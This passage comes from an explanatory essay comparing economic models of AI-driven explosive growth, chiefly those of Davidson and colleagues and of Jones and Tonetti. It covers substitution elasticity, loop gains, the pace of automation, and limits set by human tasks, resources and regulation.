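The result is much weaker if software research also needs computing for experiments. Ho and Whitfill's budget figures for OpenAI gave computing a weight of about two thirds. In this scenario the supply of computing grows because chips improve and output buys more of them, but only about a third as fast as the AI workforce. Accounting for this lowers the gain from 1.52 to 0.98, just below the threshold. If r for software were 1.9 instead of 1.2, the gain would be about 1.4. The uncertainty about AI research therefore also applies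 to the whole economy, although hardware and investment make the condition easier to meet.

All these figures also assume that σ is one across the economy. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do, and describe the six-year figure as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### How much are infinitely productive machines worth?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume instead that σ is well below one, so that every task is essential. They call the scarcest tasks weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix almost instantly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

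Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share c of all costs, and nothing else changes. Those tasks stop holding back output, but the others still do, and output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which makes up about 2 per cent of American output, and to all cognitive work, which they take to be half of labour's two-thirds share:

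| σ | Infinite productivity in software | Infinite productivity in all cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% more output | 19% more |
| 0.5 | 2% more | 50% more |
| 0.75 | 6% more | 3.4 times as much |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The first column understates what AI software could do because it includes only what software already does. The second column is the better guide, but its values vary enormously with σ. It also assumes that people keep doing the same tasks, so it leaves out any discoveries that would let machines do those tasks too.

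There is decent evidence that σ is below one. If it were one and tasks had equal weight, capital's share of income would equal the share of tasks that machines do. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 per cent. Machines took over more tasks, but each task became so cheap that spending on it fell. Similarly, Jones's slides from May 2026 show that computers still account for only a few per cent of American income, despite a huge fall in the price of computing.

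The count of automated tasks is the weakest part of this evidence. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". Halving the estimated rate of automation cuts the estimated gap between machines' and people's annual rates of improvement from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. But the count would have to be very wrong to make σ equal to one, because capital's share has hardly changed for most of the period.

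### An explosion that takes decades

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = −2, so r is one third. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. A firm switches a task from workers to machines when both cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first, but the firm gains as the machines keep improving. Growth raises wages, which makes further automation profitable, and part of the additional output pays for research.

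If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the baseline between these cases, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The loop gain is then

r·(θ_L + θ_K·k/(1 − k)),

where θ_L and θ_K are the percentage improvements in human and machine productivity from 1 per cent more ideas, and k is capital's long-run share of income. If the gain is below one, long-run growth of income per person is n·gain/(1 − gain), where n is population growth.

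The draft of January 2026 became known for its modest forecast that income would be only 4 per cent above its previous trend by 2040 and 19 per cent above it by 2060. Jones and Tonetti's March draft lowers σ and adds a second scenario, in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry:

| | January, past pattern | March, past pattern | March, computer industry |
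|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Machines improve faster than people by | 5 points a year | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Loop gain | 1.40 | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Income in 2040 relative to trend | 4% higher | 3% higher | 2.4 times |
| Income in 2060 relative to trend | 19% higher | 13% higher | infinite by about then |
| Long run | growth explodes | growth of 19% a year | growth explodes |

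The two forecasts based on the past pattern look alike until 2060, although growth explodes in only one of them. A loop gain of 1.40 is well above the threshold, but growth in the January draft starts at only 1.4 per cent a year. If a single equation governed growth, the singularity would come after 178 years (1/(0.40·0.014)). The same formula gives about 23 years for the computer-industry scenario, but the full simulation takes about 40 because people still have to do the tasks not yet automated.

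The numbers have continued to change. In Jones's May slides, income is 15 per cent above trend in 2060 if the past pattern continues, while in the faster scenario growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's July blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), describes a version with σ at 0.2. The forecasts for the past pattern change little between versions because Jones and Tonetti fit each version to the same history of slow growth.

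That history may be a poor guide if AI makes research more productive. In the January draft, a single 25 per cent increase in research productivity puts income 22 per cent above trend by 2040, compared with 4 per cent without the increase. The forecast of a slow start therefore depends on AI helping research no more than earlier kinds of automation did.

### Substitution and the speed of automation

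The two groups make different assumptions about much more than σ:

| | Davidson and colleagues, six-year scenario | Jones and Tonetti, past pattern | Jones and Tonetti, computer industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Automation | all software research and 5% of other tasks | 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year at first | 4% of remaining human tasks a year at first |
| Research | separate fields for software, hardware and other technology | one stock of ideas, φ = −2 | one stock of ideas, φ = −2 |
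| Singularity | within six years | none | by about 2060 |

Jones and Tonetti approximate the loop gain as

(human productivity growth + z/(1 − σ)) / (initial growth of output),

where z is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With human productivity growing by 0.5 per cent, z at 1.7 per cent, σ at 0.3 and initial output growth of 3 per cent, the gain is about 1. Raising σ to 0.5 increases it to 1.3. Raising z to 4 per cent instead increases it to 2.1, and σ would have to rise to 0.7 to have the same effect. Within the range that Jones and Tonetti consider, the speed of automation therefore matters more than the elasticity.

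This helps explain why both groups can be right about their own models. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important. As AI workers multiply, each additional one adds less to output because their work becomes abundant relative to what people do. But they show that growth can still explode if machines take over new tasks fast enough to offset this. Growth can also explode in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines have taken over the last weak links.

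With a constant capital share, output per person grows at roughly the rate of human productivity growth plus z/(1 − σ). If σ is 0.3, growth of 30 per cent a year needs a z of about 21 per cent, which means the tasks left to people would have to halve about every three years. At the historical rate of 1.7 per cent, they halve about every 41 years. For growth to explode, z itself would have to keep rising.

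Automation that fast seems possible for work done on a computer. Tadepalli's figures for AI research imply that machines take over about nine tenths of the remaining human work each year, though the estimate relies on very few long tasks. Physical work is harder to automate, and Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep caring for confused elderly patients, rewiring renovated buildings and teaching kindergarten for at least several decades.

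Bayesian Investor expects human-level robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. On this view, σ between human and machine tasks hardly matters, because human labour will soon stop being the weak link. Bayesian Investor points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. This is a fair criticism of extrapolating the past pattern. The evidence that robots will advance as fast as software is weaker, since the post relies largely on benchmarks for cognitive work and assumes that physical tasks will follow the same pattern.

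A better reason to doubt the slow forecast is that some human tasks may not limit the loop. Jones and Tonetti assume that research and new machines are made from the same final output as everything else, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers slows chip research as much as it slows consumption growth. In reality, a chip factory run by robots would not need more kindergarten teachers to double its output. If machines could do all the tasks in mining, construction, manufacturing and research, these sectors could expand very fast while care and teaching remained scarce. Official growth figures might understate this expansion, because the scarce human services would take up a rising share of spending.

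### Land, energy and regulation

Factors other than human labour could also hold back growth. Davidson and colleagues mention physical constraints on building computing capacity, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, objects that critics who appeal to physical limits, or to other inputs that investment cannot increase, rarely calculate how much growth those limits would still allow.

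For a rough calculation using the formulas above, suppose that machines do all the work and natural resources earn 10 per cent of income. If σ is one, the loop gain is r/0.1, or 3.2 with r at 0.32, and growth still explodes. If σ is 0.5, even infinitely productive machines can raise output only tenfold from a fixed supply of resources, and if σ is 0.3, only 2.7-fold. New technology could relax these limits by getting more out of each acre or unit of energy. The outcome then depends on how fast resource productivity improves, just as the outcome in Jones and Tonetti depends on how fast people improve at the tasks left to them.

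Governments could also prevent an explosion, but according to the review, probably not for long. A lasting halt would generally require worldwide coordination and perhaps control over many separate developers, while the incentives to use advanced AI are strong and the cost of training it is falling. Governments could slow growth more easily, for example by requiring a person to approve each new drug or building plan. Such a rule keeps a human task in production however capable the machines are, and when σ is low, a few of these rules could hold back a large part of the economy.
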